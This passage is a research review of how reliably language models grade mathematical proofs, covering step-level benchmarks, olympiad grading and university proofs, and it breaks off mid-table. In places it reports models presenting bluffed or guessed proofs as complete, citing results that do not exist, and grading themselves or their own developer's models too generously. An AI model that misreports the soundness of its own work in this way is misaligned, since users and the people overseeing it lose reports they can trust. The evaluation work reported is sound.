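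The wording of the request also affects the score. When the researchers had GPT-5 judge each step and took the first one it marked wrong, instead of asking directly for the first wrong step, its location score rose to 75.7. The same change raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 52.5 to 62.8 but lowered that of ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B from 45.2 to 33.6. Pandit and colleagues suggest that judging every step makes a model look more closely, which helps only if it is good at judging steps.

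Step scores can also credit one discovery several times. The 158 flawed solutions contain about five flawed steps each, and a step can fail just because it depends on an earlier flawed step. A grader that finds the first error and follows its consequences gets credit for that step and for each later step that fails because of it.

### Process reward models on olympiad problems

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B was the leading process reward model on ProcessBench, with a score of 78.3, but it scored 37.3 on the same task in Hard2Verify. Pandit and colleagues used 100 of Hard2Verify's 200 solutions to choose the cut-off between passing and failing scores. The percentages are consistent with a test on the other 100, of which only 18 were valid, so the second score is probably based on few solutions. The 41-point drop is still too large to be due to chance.

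Llama-3.3-70B, a general-purpose model, fell even further, from 58.0 to 2.5. Its step verdicts rejected only 16% of flawed solutions, while those of Qwen's process reward model rejected 78%. However, Qwen's model located the first error in only 28% of flawed solutions, and it also rejected almost half of the valid ones.

Pandit and colleagues trace the weakness of process reward models to their training, which teaches them to predict whether a step could lead to a correct final answer. A proof may have no final answer. Researchers still mostly develop these models on easier material. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), Qwen's model from early 2025 still had the best overall ProcessBench score in the comparison, though a new method beat it on the MATH problems. *GPRM* (November 2026) also relies on ProcessBench, along with PRMBench, which uses planted errors.

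### Lenient graders and extra computation

The weakest graders in Hard2Verify marked nearly every step as correct. The strongest general-purpose model caught 79% of flawed steps and the weakest caught about 10%, though the weakest passed slightly more of the valid steps. The ranking roughly matches the models' ability to solve hard problems, and Pandit and colleagues suggest that a grader may need some of that ability to recognise errors.

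The errors that models missed were often gaps in reasoning. In one solution to an IMO shortlist problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that two expressions agreed at a single point and then treated them as identical polynomials. Seed-OSS-36B accepted the step without mentioning the gap. It also accepted a step in which Claude Sonnet 4 divided a problem into cases and left one out.

Graders scored higher when they reasoned for longer. Raising the reasoning effort from low to high increased the step score of gpt-oss-120b from 61.5 to 74.6 and that of the smaller gpt-oss-20b from 59.7 to 70.9. Running gpt-oss-20b several times at low effort and taking a majority vote on each step made almost no difference, even with 16 runs. The researchers attribute this to the sequential nature of proof checking, which means several quick checks can't replace a careful one.

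A later experiment suggests that the voting rule was also at fault. In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran gpt-oss-120b three times on Hard2Verify at high effort. A majority vote scored 67.4, about the same as the single runs, but the score rose to 80.2 when a step was failed if any run had flagged it. The runs had caught different errors, and the majority vote discarded those that only one run had found.

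### Whether checking is easier than solving

Pandit and colleagues also compared how well each model writes correct steps with how well it judges them. They had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 grade their own solutions. For each problem, they compared the share of steps that the experts had passed with the share on which the model's verdict matched the experts'. The second share was higher for almost every problem, and they concluded that checking tends to be easier than solving.

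This comparison sets a low bar. A grader that passed every step would agree with the experts on exactly the valid steps, so it would seem to check as well as it solves without finding any errors. A grader scores higher than that whenever the flawed steps it catches outnumber the valid steps it wrongly fails. Claude Sonnet 4's verdicts on the whole test set matched the experts' on about 75% of steps, well above the 58% that were valid, although it missed more than half of the flawed steps. The experiment shows that the models recognised some faults in their own work, but a grader can meet this standard and still be too lenient to certify a proof.

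### Right answers with wrong steps

In Zheng and colleagues' data, experts found a wrong step in some of the solutions that had right answers: 3.5% for grade-school problems, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH.

*Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in two stronger open models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. Of 146 competition problems with a final answer, the models answered 117 correctly, but graduate students with competition experience judged the reasoning sound in only 49.6% of those. On the IMO problems, the models gave 13 right answers, none with sound reasoning.

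One of the problems concerns a function f with f(0) = 1008 that satisfies two conditions for every real x:

- f(x + 4) − f(x) ≤ 2(x + 1)
- f(x + 12) − f(x) ≥ 6(x + 5)

The task is to find f(2016)/2016. The model's solution starts by assuming that f is quadratic, f(x) = ax² + bx + c. The conditions then give a = 1/4 and b = −1/2, and f(0) gives c = 1008. So f(2016) is 1,016,064, and dividing by 2016 gives 504, the right answer.

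The problem does not require f to be quadratic. Adding sin(πx/2) to the model's function gives another function that meets every condition, because this term repeats every 4 units and is 0 at x = 0. The answer does not change, because the term is also 0 at x = 2016.

A valid solution applies the first condition three times, at x, x + 4 and x + 8. This gives f(x + 12) − f(x) ≤ 2(x + 1) + 2(x + 5) + 2(x + 9) = 6(x + 5). The second condition gives the reverse inequality, so all the inequalities are equalities. Adding f(x + 4) − f(x) = 2(x + 1) from x = 0 to x = 2012 in steps of 4 gives f(2016) without assuming anything about the shape of f.

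Guo and colleagues classify this as a solution by guess, a category that covers about a third of the flawed solutions. They report in their introduction that 57.7% of the sampled solutions to problems from OpenMathReasoning, a public dataset, were flawed. This appears to be a mistake, since their results give 57.7% as the share of correct answers on that dataset that had sound reasoning.

The evidence for newer models is weaker. In August 2026, Wang and colleagues had a panel of four models look for errors in 1,920 solutions written by NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super. The problems came from the 2026 AIME, an American math competition with numerical answers. The panel flagged about a third of the solutions with correct answers. No human checked these judgments, and the panel also counted minor slips, so the true share of unsound solutions could be much lower.

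### How far the scores have moved

Wang and colleagues also provide the closest comparison with the original Hard2Verify results. With the original prompt, GPT-5.4 scored 85.3 on step verdicts, compared with 85.8 for GPT-5 a year earlier. The difference is well within the margin of error, so OpenAI's models had not improved on this measure.

For their other tests, Wang and colleagues used their own prompt, which asks for a list of specific defects and discourages vague criticism. With this prompt, GPT-5.4 scored 83.9, Claude Opus 4.6 73.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 71.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 69.5. Opus 4.6 accepted about 90% of valid steps but caught only 62.5% of flawed ones, while GPT-5.4 accepted about 85% of valid steps and caught 83% of flawed ones.

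These scores are hard to compare with the earlier ones because the prompt changed. The same model, gpt-oss-120b, scored 74.6 with the original prompt but only 65 to 69 with the new one. Gemini 3.1 Pro's result is therefore weak evidence that it grades worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 83.1 with the original prompt. The rise from 60.4 for Claude Sonnet 4 to 71.2 for Sonnet 4.6 is more likely to be a real improvement, since the new prompt seems to lower scores. Wang and colleagues did not score error location, so they have no newer figure to compare with GPT-5's 69.7.

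Scores were lower on DeltaBench, which contains 1,236 long chains of thought on mathematics, science, code and general reasoning. GPT-5.4 had a balanced F1 of 61.8, and human annotators had marked only 17% of the sections it flagged. The annotators marked unhelpful sections as well as wrong ones, so the task differs from checking a proof.

ProcessBench has become less informative about the strongest models. Wang and colleagues left it out because its solutions are short and its problems have been public for years, so models may have seen them in training. Its olympiad-level solutions average about 760 tokens (word fragments), compared with about 2,000 in Hard2Verify. Other researchers also use Hard2Verify, which is harder. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), for example, uses it to test a way of rewriting proofs before grading.

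### Changing how strict a grader is

A lenient grader may be unable to detect an error, or it may be able to detect it but tend to approve anyway. In *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for this tendency inside small open models. They call false acceptances under-critical mistakes and false rejections over-critical ones.

In one under-critical case, a solution simplified (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44 instead of x + 59, and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B repeated the wrong arithmetic and approved the step. In an over-critical case, it rejected a correct calculation of a rectangle's area because of which side the solution treated as the length. In both cases, the explanation seemed to justify a verdict the model had already reached. Zhou and colleagues suspected that the verdict was already present in the model's internal activity at the blank line before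 its discussion of the step.

To test this, the researchers had the model grade each of 500 flawed solutions 16 times. They kept the solutions that it sometimes passed and sometimes rejected after correctly identifying the faulty step. They recorded the model's internal activity at the blank line before it discussed that step, averaged it separately for the two outcomes, and subtracted one average from the other. Adding this difference to the model's activity while it graded new solutions made it stricter. Adding a second difference, computed the same way from valid solutions, made it more lenient.

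On the MATH part of ProcessBench, the strict setting cut Qwen3-8B's under-critical mistakes by up to a third, and the lenient setting cut its over-critical mistakes by up to 56.5%. Applying either setting to every solution lowered one error rate but raised the other. Zhou and colleagues therefore added a small classifier that predicts whether a solution is valid, and used its prediction to choose the setting.

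This method, VerifySteer, raised Qwen3-8B's average on ProcessBench from 69.9 to 72.3. On Hard2Verify, it raised the error-location score from 29.1 to 33.4 for Qwen3-8B and from 41.5 to 51.1 for FARE-20B, a model trained specifically for grading. FARE-20B located the first error in 37% of flawed solutions, up from 28.5%, and also accepted slightly more of the valid ones.

The gain for Qwen3-8B on Hard2Verify is doubtful, because Pandit and colleagues had reported 34.3 for the same model without steering, slightly more than Zhou and colleagues obtained with it. The change in strictness is better supported. It suggests that some false acceptances come from a tendency to approve, because the same model could find the error on another attempt. But FARE-20B still failed to locate the error in more than 60% of flawed solutions, so leniency was only part of the problem.

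### Step boundaries and fatal errors

A proof has no natural division into steps. A language model set the step boundaries in ProcessBench, and the models that wrote the solutions set them in Hard2Verify. A long step is more likely to contain an error than a short one, and a solution with many steps has more influence on the step score. Wang and colleagues warn that rates per step depend on how finely a program divides the text. Scores for whole solutions avoid much of this problem, but they don't show whether the grader found the right error.

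In *NCV*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) broke steps into smaller claims, had a model give each claim three yes-or-no verdicts, and combined the verdicts. On olympiad problems in ProcessBench, Llama-3.3-70B located 49.0% of errors with this method, up from 30.9% when it read the whole solution once, but it passed 54.3% of valid solutions, down from 90.0%. Some of the change may come from the repeated verdicts rather than the finer division. With Qwen2.5-32B, the method also raised the average score from 45.2 to either 61.4 or 69.0, as the paper's tables give different figures for the same configuration.

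The first error is also not always the one that invalidates the proof. In the *AdvancedMathBench* proof about closed curves, the first error is a recoverable sign error in step 5. Under a first-error rule, a grader that missed it but identified the fatal gap in step 9 would get no credit. Hard2Verify has the same limitation, since its annotators recorded every error "no matter how minor".

Even a careful reader can name a later error and miss the first. In another solution from Guo and colleagues' collection, a triangle has corners A at (0, 0) and B at (3, 4), and the bisector of the angle at A runs along the x-axis. Step 3 uses 0 instead of 4 for B's y-coordinate and places the third corner, C, on the x-axis. This is impossible, because the bisector would then run along a side of the triangle. The last step simplifies 5(x − 3)/(x − 5) to 3, which is also wrong but happens to give the right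 answer. Guo and colleagues' note mentions only the last step, but the ProcessBench rule would require naming step 3.

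## Model graders compared with human experts on olympiad proofs

Step labels test only part of a grader's work, but olympiad proofs can test all of it. Experienced people already mark these proofs out of 7 by fairly settled conventions, so researchers can compare a model's marks with theirs. Since early 2025, the results have ranged from gross over-marking to almost complete agreement.

### The 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad

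The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) sets six proof problems for the country's strongest high-school students. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave leading models the 2025 problems within hours of their release in March, and later extended the test to eleven models. Each model tried each problem four times, for a total of 264 solutions.

Four people graded the solutions, each of whom had been on a national olympiad team or reached the last stage of selection for one. The USAMO publishes no marking schemes, so the researchers checked solutions from a mathematics forum and used them to write their own schemes. The graders practised on three problems from 2024. Two graders then marked each solution independently and recorded where it first failed. They did not know which model had written each solution, though anonymity was incomplete for five models added after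 the first round.

The best model, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1, averaged 12.6 points out of 42. Seven of the eleven models averaged 2 points or less, and only one of the 168 solutions from those seven earned full marks.

Human contestants usually know when they have failed to solve a problem, but the models almost always presented a finished proof. The only notable exceptions were two attempts in which o3 wrote that it could not give a rigorous solution. The graders found that proofs covered gaps in several ways. Some, especially those by o3-mini, called a crucial step "trivial". Others checked a pattern in small cases and asserted that it always held. Gemini 2.5 Pro often cited results that do not exist.

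Problem 5 shows why small cases are tempting. It asks for which positive integers k the expression

(1/(n + 1)) × (the sum of the k-th powers of the binomial coefficients C(n, 0), C(n, 1), …, C(n, n))

is a whole number for every positive integer n. When n = 2, the coefficients are 1, 2 and 1, so 3 must divide 2ᵏ + 2. This happens exactly when k is even, and a single line therefore rules out every odd k. The hard part is to prove that every even k works for every n, which no list of checked cases can do. No model averaged more than 0.3 points out of 7 on this problem. Alibaba's QwQ correctly concluded that all even numbers work and then gave the single number 2 as its final answer. Petrov and colleagues blame training that rewards models for putting one answer in a box.

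The researchers then asked three models to grade the same solutions. Each grader received the marking scheme, a verified solution and an example of a graded proof. The table gives average totals out of 42 for six of the eleven models, followed by the average for all eleven.

| Model that wrote the proofs | Human experts | Claude 3.7 as grader | o3-mini as grader | o4-mini as grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
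| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 12.6 | 15.2 | 18.4 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 19.3 | 19.6 | 13.8 |
| o4-mini | 8.0 | 23.3 | 21.3 | 15.9 |
| QwQ | 1.2 | 18.8 | 23.8 | 7.1 |
| o1-pro | 1.2 | 21.0 | 19.3 | 12.8 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 17.1 | 19.5 | 11.1 |
| Average of all eleven | 4.6 | 17.5 | 18.7 | 9.4 |

Petrov and colleagues report that the graders inflated scores by a factor of up to 22. The largest inflation was in o3-mini's grading of its own solutions, which it gave 19.5 points and the experts gave 0.9. The factor is so large partly because the experts' score was close to zero. On average, o3-mini's scores exceeded the experts' by about 14 points out of 42, Claude 3.7's by about 13 and o4-mini's by about 5. The best of the three, o4-mini, also gave OpenAI's models 41.3% more points than their proofs deserved relative to the other models, so Petrov and colleagues judged it unsuitable as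 a sole grader. In May 2025, *MathArena* (2025), a paper about the same group's website for testing models on new competitions, still called automated grading "currently insufficient for proof-based problems".

The experiment shows that these graders gave inflated marks to bad reasoning, even when they had a correct solution, but not how many flawed proofs they would have accepted. o3-mini's average, for example, was about 3 points per proof, which a grader could reach by giving 3 points to every worthless proof and never passing one as complete.

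### How often experts agree with each other

Measuring how often model graders are right requires many proofs that people have marked simply as valid or invalid. Largely the same team, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), supplied them in mid-2025 with *The Open Proof Corpus*. It contains 5,062 proofs by six models, on 1,010 problems from contests such as the USAMO and the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Thirteen judges with olympiad backgrounds labelled the proofs over four weeks and passed 43%. They could abstain, or mark a verdict as uncertain, which they did for fewer than 3% of the proofs.

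Two judges labelled about a tenth of the corpus separately and agreed on 90.4% of those proofs. If each judge errs independently with probability p, two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²

This gives p ≈ 5%, so a single judge would be right about 95% of the time. The 90.4% figure is a rate of agreement, although later writers sometimes quote it as human accuracy. It is still the fair comparison for a model, because a model's "accuracy" on this corpus is also its agreement with human labels, so a model that was always right would score about 95%.

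The table lists single-grading accuracies from the first version of the study. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) reprinted them in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* and added two rows that use no language model as a grader.

| Grader | Agreement with human verdicts |
|---|---|
| Second human judge | 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.4% |
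| 8-billion-parameter model trained on the corpus | 83.8% |
| o4-mini | 83.8% |
| o3 | 83.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 81.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.9% |
| Small classifier on text features (added) | 75.3% |
| Qwen3-30B | 74.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B | 70.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.6% |
| Keyword rule (added) | 65.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.4% |

A later version of the study adds GPT-5, released in August 2025, with a score of 90.8%. It also reports 88.1% instead of 83.8% for the specially trained small model, so scores from the two versions may not be comparable. The test set has only 292 proofs, so gaps of two or three points mean little.

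Dekoninck and colleagues describe GPT-5's result as on a par with human performance. That is a fair reading of the number, but human graders also tend to accept flawed proofs. When the project's coordinator looked into disagreements between judges, most came from one judge overlooking an error in a proof. If an error is subtle enough that both judges miss it, they count as agreeing, and a model that misses it too counts as accurate. The calculation of a 5% error rate assumes that both judges miss an error no more often than chance would produce, which is doubtful for errors that are hard to see.

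A model also helped the judges for most of the project. After several hundred proofs, the team began showing them o4-mini's summaries of possible gaps, without a verdict. The judges said the summaries made them faster and better at spotting errors. Their agreement with o4-mini did not change significantly afterwards, which is some evidence that the summaries did not sway them.

The two added rows show a different weakness, which is that a grader can reach 75% on this corpus without following any mathematics. The keyword rule calls a proof valid if it contains three hyphens in a row and the problem doesn't contain the word "triangle", and otherwise invalid. It beats GPT-4.1 because models usually fail at geometry, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more of the valid proofs, separate their sections with hyphens. The classifier, a small network that is given only a numerical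 summary of the text, does better than Claude Sonnet 4. Nobody has shown that the language models relied on such cues, but only a grader's margin above 75% is good evidence that it can check a proof.

### High correlations and wrong verdicts

Google DeepMind compared model and human graders on a larger scale in work for its 2025 IMO entry. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) built IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 olympiad-style proof problems, each with a marking guide. Human experts could give any whole-number score from 0 to 7, but the guide focuses on four grades: 7 for a correct proof, 6 for one with minor errors, 1 for a mostly wrong one with some relevant results, and 0 for a worthless one.

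Luong and colleagues' grader, ProofAutoGrader, is Gemini 2.5 Pro prompted with the problem, the proof, a reference solution and the marking guide. Across the public models they tested, its average scores correlated with the experts' at 0.93 to 0.96, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. They call it a reasonable proxy but "not yet a perfect substitute for human experts", and they used human grades for all their main results on proofs. They had more confidence in a second grader, which only compares final answers with a key. It accepted 517 of 525 correct answers and one of 275 wrong ones.

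A correlation of 0.95 sounds like a grader that is nearly always right, but it describes averages over many proofs. If v is again the share of a system's proofs that are valid, p the valid-pass rate and c the flaw-catch rate, the grader will pass

p·v + (1 − c)(1 − v) = (1 − c) + (p + c − 1)·v

of the system's proofs. This is a straight line in v. If the grader treats every system alike and sees enough proofs from each, its scores will correlate perfectly with the true ones whenever p + c is more than 1, however many flawed proofs it accepts.

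If a grader passes 95% of valid proofs and catches only 60% of flawed ones, three systems whose proofs are valid 10%, 50% and 90% of the time will receive pass rates of 45.5%, 67.5% and 89.5%. The pass rates rank the systems correctly, and their correlation with the true rates of valid proofs is exactly 1. Yet of every 1,000 proofs by the weakest system, the grader accepts 455, of which 360 are flawed.

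On the harder half of IMO-ProofBench, experts scored 13 of the 15 systems below 25% and Google's own IMO system at 65.7%. An outlier like that can produce a high correlation between the grader's scores and the experts' scores, even if the grader ranks the other systems poorly.

A noisy grader may be good enough for comparing models. Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, argue that a measure preserves the order of models on average if it favours none of them and does better than guessing. Bias is a bigger problem than noise. On USAMO 2025, o4-mini's total marks for the eleven models correlate with the experts' at only about 0.65, mainly because it inflated the marks of o1-pro and o3-mini. When o3-mini is the grader, the correlation is below 0.2.

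An unreliable grader can also be good enough to choose among several attempts at one problem, since it only has to pick a valid proof over a flawed one. In the Open Proof Corpus, a randomly chosen o4-mini attempt was valid 26% of the time. Ordinary selection by a model raised this to 36%, and ranking the attempts against each other raised it to 47%. Neither result helps someone who has only one proof and wants to know whether it is valid.

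Luong and colleagues also released IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 solutions with human grades, to test verdicts on single proofs. The solutions are internal Google models' attempts at the harder problems, and the four grades are roughly equally common. About a quarter of the proofs therefore count as valid if the cut-off is 7 points, and about half if it is 6.

### GPT-5 and 48 wrong proofs

Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, ran into the problem of single verdicts in November 2025 while comparing ways to pick the best of many proofs by gpt-oss-120b. One method generates up to 256 proofs of a problem, has a model compare them in a knockout tournament, and then grades the 16 survivors 32 times each. They wanted quick feedback on how well such methods did on problems 5 and 6 of USAMO 2025 without grading every proof themselves, so they collected 24 candidate proofs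 of each problem and asked GPT-5 to judge them.

GPT-5 passed 7 of 48 olympiad proofs, all of which had critical mathematical errors. Neither adding a correct solution to the prompt nor taking a majority vote over five gradings stopped it from accepting flawed proofs.

The paper gives GPT-5's accuracy as 87.2%, but 41 out of 48 is 85.4%, which makes the false acceptance rate 14.6%. With so few proofs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 27%. That range is too narrow, because the proofs concern only two problems and some probably share the same mistake.

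Catching 85% of flawed proofs is good by the standards of 2025, but it was useless here because none of the proofs were valid. An automatic evaluation would have credited gpt-oss-120b with solving two of the hardest problems on the exam about 15% of the time, although it never solved either. The grader, GPT-5, is considerably stronger than gpt-oss-120b, so using a stronger model as the grader is not a sufficient safeguard.

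The majority vote also failed to reject these proofs, so GPT-5 seems to have found the same arguments convincing each time. If its errors had been random, the four other readings would usually have outvoted the bad one. The proofs may also have been unusually persuasive. Several of the tested methods use a model's judgment to select proofs, so some of the 48 had probably already passed one model grader before GPT-5 read them.

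The same models look much better on ProofBench, a set of 429 expert-graded competition proofs. Sadegh Mahdavi and colleagues note that leading graders exceed 90% accuracy on it, but still advise human checking when valid proofs are rare and much depends on the verdict.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and partial credit

A month earlier, Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025), in *RefGrader*, had reached a more favourable conclusion about verdicts. They reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro could "reliably flag incorrect (including subtly incorrect) solutions" and failed mainly when awarding partial credit.

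The researchers used two sets of proofs. For the first, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote one solution to each of 90 problems from the IMO shortlists of 2017 to 2023. Experts marked the errors and gave each solution a grade from 1 to 4, where 3 means that one non-trivial part of the proof is missing. The second set consists of 385 solutions by twelve models to problems from the IMO and USAMO of 2025, with human scores from the MathArena website. Most of these had scored 0, so the researchers kept only about one in seven of the zeros to balance the set.

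When Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the proofs in a single call without a reference solution, its marks differed from the experts' by an average of 2.32 points on the MathArena set and 1.76 on the shortlist set. Giving every proof the average mark would have produced smaller errors of 1.87 and 1.68. Gemini's marks still correlated with the experts' at 0.67 and 0.60, because it generally gave good proofs higher marks than bad ones. A constant shift doesn't affect correlation, and Gemini's marks were too high across almost the whole scale. It rarely gave less than 3 points, even to proofs that deserved 0.

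Hamed Mahdavi and colleagues then built a longer procedure in which Gemini works from known solutions:

1. It sorts the available reference solutions into groups that use similar ideas.
2. It picks the group closest to the proof it has to grade.
3. It breaks the reference solution into its main ideas and the smaller steps under each.
4. It divides the 7 points among those ideas and so writes a marking scheme.
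5. It looks for errors in the proof, including contradictions with the reference solution, and applies the scheme.

The researchers tried several versions of the scheme. One gives more points to ideas that are harder to think of. Another gives points for milestones, which are intermediate results that the proof establishes by any route.

| Procedure | MathArena: average error | MathArena: within 1 point | Shortlist: average error | Shortlist: within 1 point |
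|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | 2.32 | 32% | 1.76 | 50% |
| Similar reference solution, no marking scheme | 2.27 | 29% | 1.58 | 51% |
| Reference solution and marking scheme | 1.49 | 63% | 1.26 | 66% |
| Scheme weighted by difficulty of ideas | 1.33 | 67% | 1.19 | 69% |
| Scheme based on milestones | 1.26 | 63% | 1.20 | 68% |

A reference solution alone changed little on the MathArena set, and most of the gain came with the marking scheme. Grading a proof several times and averaging the marks consistently improved only the version weighted by difficulty, so the extra computation does not explain the gain. A version that combined difficulty with milestones did worse than versions that used either one alone.

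These results concern marks, and there is less evidence about verdicts of correct or incorrect. Hamed Mahdavi and colleagues write that Gemini's performance "would be high" if they reduced its marks to such verdicts, but they base this on charts of the marks it gave at each true score and do not report how often it caught flawed proofs. They observe a clear separation at 5 points, but on the shortlist set a 5 corresponds to a proof with a non-trivial part missing. They also point out that complete proofs nearly always received a 6 or 7, which is evidence that Gemini accepted valid proofs but little evidence of how many flawed ones it accepted.

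### Why the two findings can both hold

The two teams disagree less than they seem to. A grader that catches 85% of flawed proofs would put most of them on the correct side of the line in the charts, and a reader could reasonably call it reliable. The GPT-5 test covered only the flawed proofs on the wrong side.

The choice of model probably explains little. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro caught almost exactly the same share of flawed steps in Hard2Verify.

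The selection of proofs probably matters more. Hamed Mahdavi and colleagues discarded most of the worthless solutions in their MathArena set, which raised the share of good ones, and included easier problems that models could often solve. The GPT-5 test used only two problems, on which none of the eleven models in *Proof or Bluff?* had averaged more than 0.6 points out of 7. A grader that can solve a problem can compare the proof with its own solution, but otherwise it has to judge the argument on its own. Supplying a correct solution should partly help with this, but it did not help GPT-5, perhaps because the supplied solution may use a different approach from the proof.

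The prompt can also greatly change how strict a grader is. Sadegh Mahdavi and colleagues ran Qwen3-30B on 204 proofs from the USAMO, the IMO and a university contest, and took the majority verdict of five gradings for each proof. With a general prompt for finding errors, the model accepted over 99% of the valid proofs, but only 18% of the proofs it accepted were valid. With a stricter prompt written for IMO problems, it accepted 87% of the valid proofs, and 58% of the proofs it accepted were valid.

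*RefGrader* also helps explain the USAMO 2025 totals. Gemini 2.5 Pro seldom gave a proof fewer than 3 points, and the marks given by o3-mini and Claude 3.7 averaged about 3 points per proof. If those older graders also seldom went below 3, much of their inflation was unearned partial credit. That would be a serious fault in a grader used to rank models or supply a training reward, but a less serious one in a grader that only checks whether a proof is complete.

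### A jury of three models on USAMO 2026

A year after *Proof or Bluff?*, the MathArena team let models do the first round of grading. *Beyond Benchmarks*, by Dekoninck and colleagues, describes how Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted a marking scheme for each of the six USAMO 2026 problems from several reference solutions. Some drafts excluded small variations on valid approaches, so the team substantially rewrote most of them. Gemini also put every proof into a standard format to keep the proofs' style from influencing the graders.

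GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, all from early 2026, then marked each proof and could run code to check calculations. If their marks differed by two points or less, the lowest one counted, because the team had found model graders "overly generous". If the gap was larger, each grader saw all three evaluations and marked the proof again, and the lowest of the new marks counted. The team had intended this second round for any gap of more than one point, but a bug in the program raised the threshold.

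Finally, the team reviewed every solution by hand, and its scores matched the jury's on almost all of them. The table shows the totals for the three models that were also on the jury, as percentages of the available points.

| Model that wrote the proofs | After human review | Jury | GPT-5.4 alone | Claude Opus 4.6 alone | Gemini 3.1 Pro alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 95.2% | 95.8% | 95.8% | 95.2% |
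| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% | 73.8% | 74.4% | 80.4% | 85.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 46.4% | 47.0% | 58.9% | 66.1% |

With four attempts at each problem, a model could earn 168 points. The review therefore added one point to Gemini's total and one to Claude's, and left GPT-5.4's unchanged. These are net changes, so corrections in opposite directions could have cancelled out, but they show none of the previous year's inflation and suggest that the jury was, if anything, slightly too strict.

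Results for the single graders were more mixed. GPT-5.4 on its own came within one point of the reviewed total for all three models, so the jury's success may be due more to one strong member than to the panel. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 are far newer than the graders of 2025, but they still over-marked the weakest set of proofs, which was Claude's own, by 32 and 20 points respectively.

Better models and hand-edited marking schemes account for some of the improvement. The team came to think the schemes mattered more than it had first thought, because small wording faults often misled the graders and caused many of the disagreements with human marks. The proofs had also changed. In 2025, experts gave the average model 4.6 points out of 42, while GPT-5.4 earned 95% of the marks in 2026. A lenient grader makes few mistakes when nearly all the proofs are correct, and every grader in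 the table was accurate on GPT-5.4's proofs. Claude's proofs are a harder test because they deserved less than half of the marks.

The human check was also weaker than in 2025, when two experts marked each solution independently before any model did. In 2026 the reviewers could read the jury's explanations while marking, which saved time but may have steered them towards the same conclusions. For the two geometry problems, many proofs ran to pages of algebra, and the reviewers assumed that the jury had found every relevant issue and mainly checked that similar issues received similar deductions. On this third of the exam, an error that all three models missed would normally have gone unpenalized in the "human" score too, and the comparison would have counted that as agreement.

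The agreement is good evidence that a careful procedure with a strong grader can reproduce the marks of experts who can see its notes. It is weaker evidence about errors that the whole jury of models missed. The team has since retired its olympiad tests, on which the best models now score close to full marks. It requires formal versions of proofs in research mathematics because it considers model graders potentially biased on such difficult tasks and human grading too slow and expensive.

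## Model graders compared with human experts on university and research proofs

Olympiad markers largely agree on what earns a point. At university level and beyond, a proof may cite theorems from elsewhere, and experts disagree about how much its writer may leave to the reader. A grader must judge whether each step is true and whether the writer has justified it well enough.

### University proofs and the 0.9 pass mark

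*QEDBench* compares seven model graders with 48 human experts on 272 problems in ten subjects, including analysis, algebra and graph theory. The researchers took the problems from advanced textbooks and qualifying exams and reworded them to make published solutions harder to recall. Five models, including Gemini 3.0 Pro and GPT-5 Pro, wrote more than 1,300 proofs. The experts, all with doctoral-level training, spent over 1,000 hours marking them. Where possible, two experts marked each problem and a third settled disagreements.

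A complete proof scored 1, one with a small oversight 0.9, and one with a small, isolated error 0.75. Worse proofs scored 0.5, 0.25 or 0. The pass mark was 0.9, so a proof that left a minor fact unexplained could pass, but one that got a minor fact wrong could not.

One algorithms problem shows how fine this distinction can be. In a graph with n vertices, every set of n/2 vertices has at least n/2 + αn neighbours. Each of the sets W₁, …, Wₖ contains at least (1 − α)n vertices. The task is to prove that some path has its first vertex in W₁, its second in W₂, and so on. A good solution runs roughly like this:

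- Let U₁ be W₁, and let each later Uᵢ₊₁ be the vertices of Wᵢ₊₁ that neighbour something in Uᵢ.
- Suppose that Uᵢ has at least n/2 vertices, and choose exactly n/2 of them. They have at least n/2 + αn neighbours.
- Wᵢ₊₁ leaves out at most αn vertices of the graph, so at least n/2 of those neighbours are in it. Uᵢ₊₁ therefore also has at least n/2 vertices.
- No Uᵢ is ever empty, and tracing back from any vertex of Uₖ gives the path.

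Each problem had its own marking scheme, or rubric. Under this problem's rubric, a proof that leaves out the tracing back scores 0.9 and passes. A proof that never chooses exactly n/2 vertices, and so applies the assumption to a set of the wrong size, scores 0.75 and fails. If the writer clearly intended that step, however, the proof scores 0.9 and passes, so the verdict can depend on what the grader thinks the writer intended.

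The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. The table gives results for GPT-5.2 Pro, from December 2025, and two older open models, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick. The valid-pass rates for GPT-5.2 Pro and Llama, and all the values in the last column, were calculated from the published figures.

| Grader | Proofs passed | Valid-pass rate | Flaw-catch rate | Share of accepted proofs that experts failed |
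|---|---|---|---|---|
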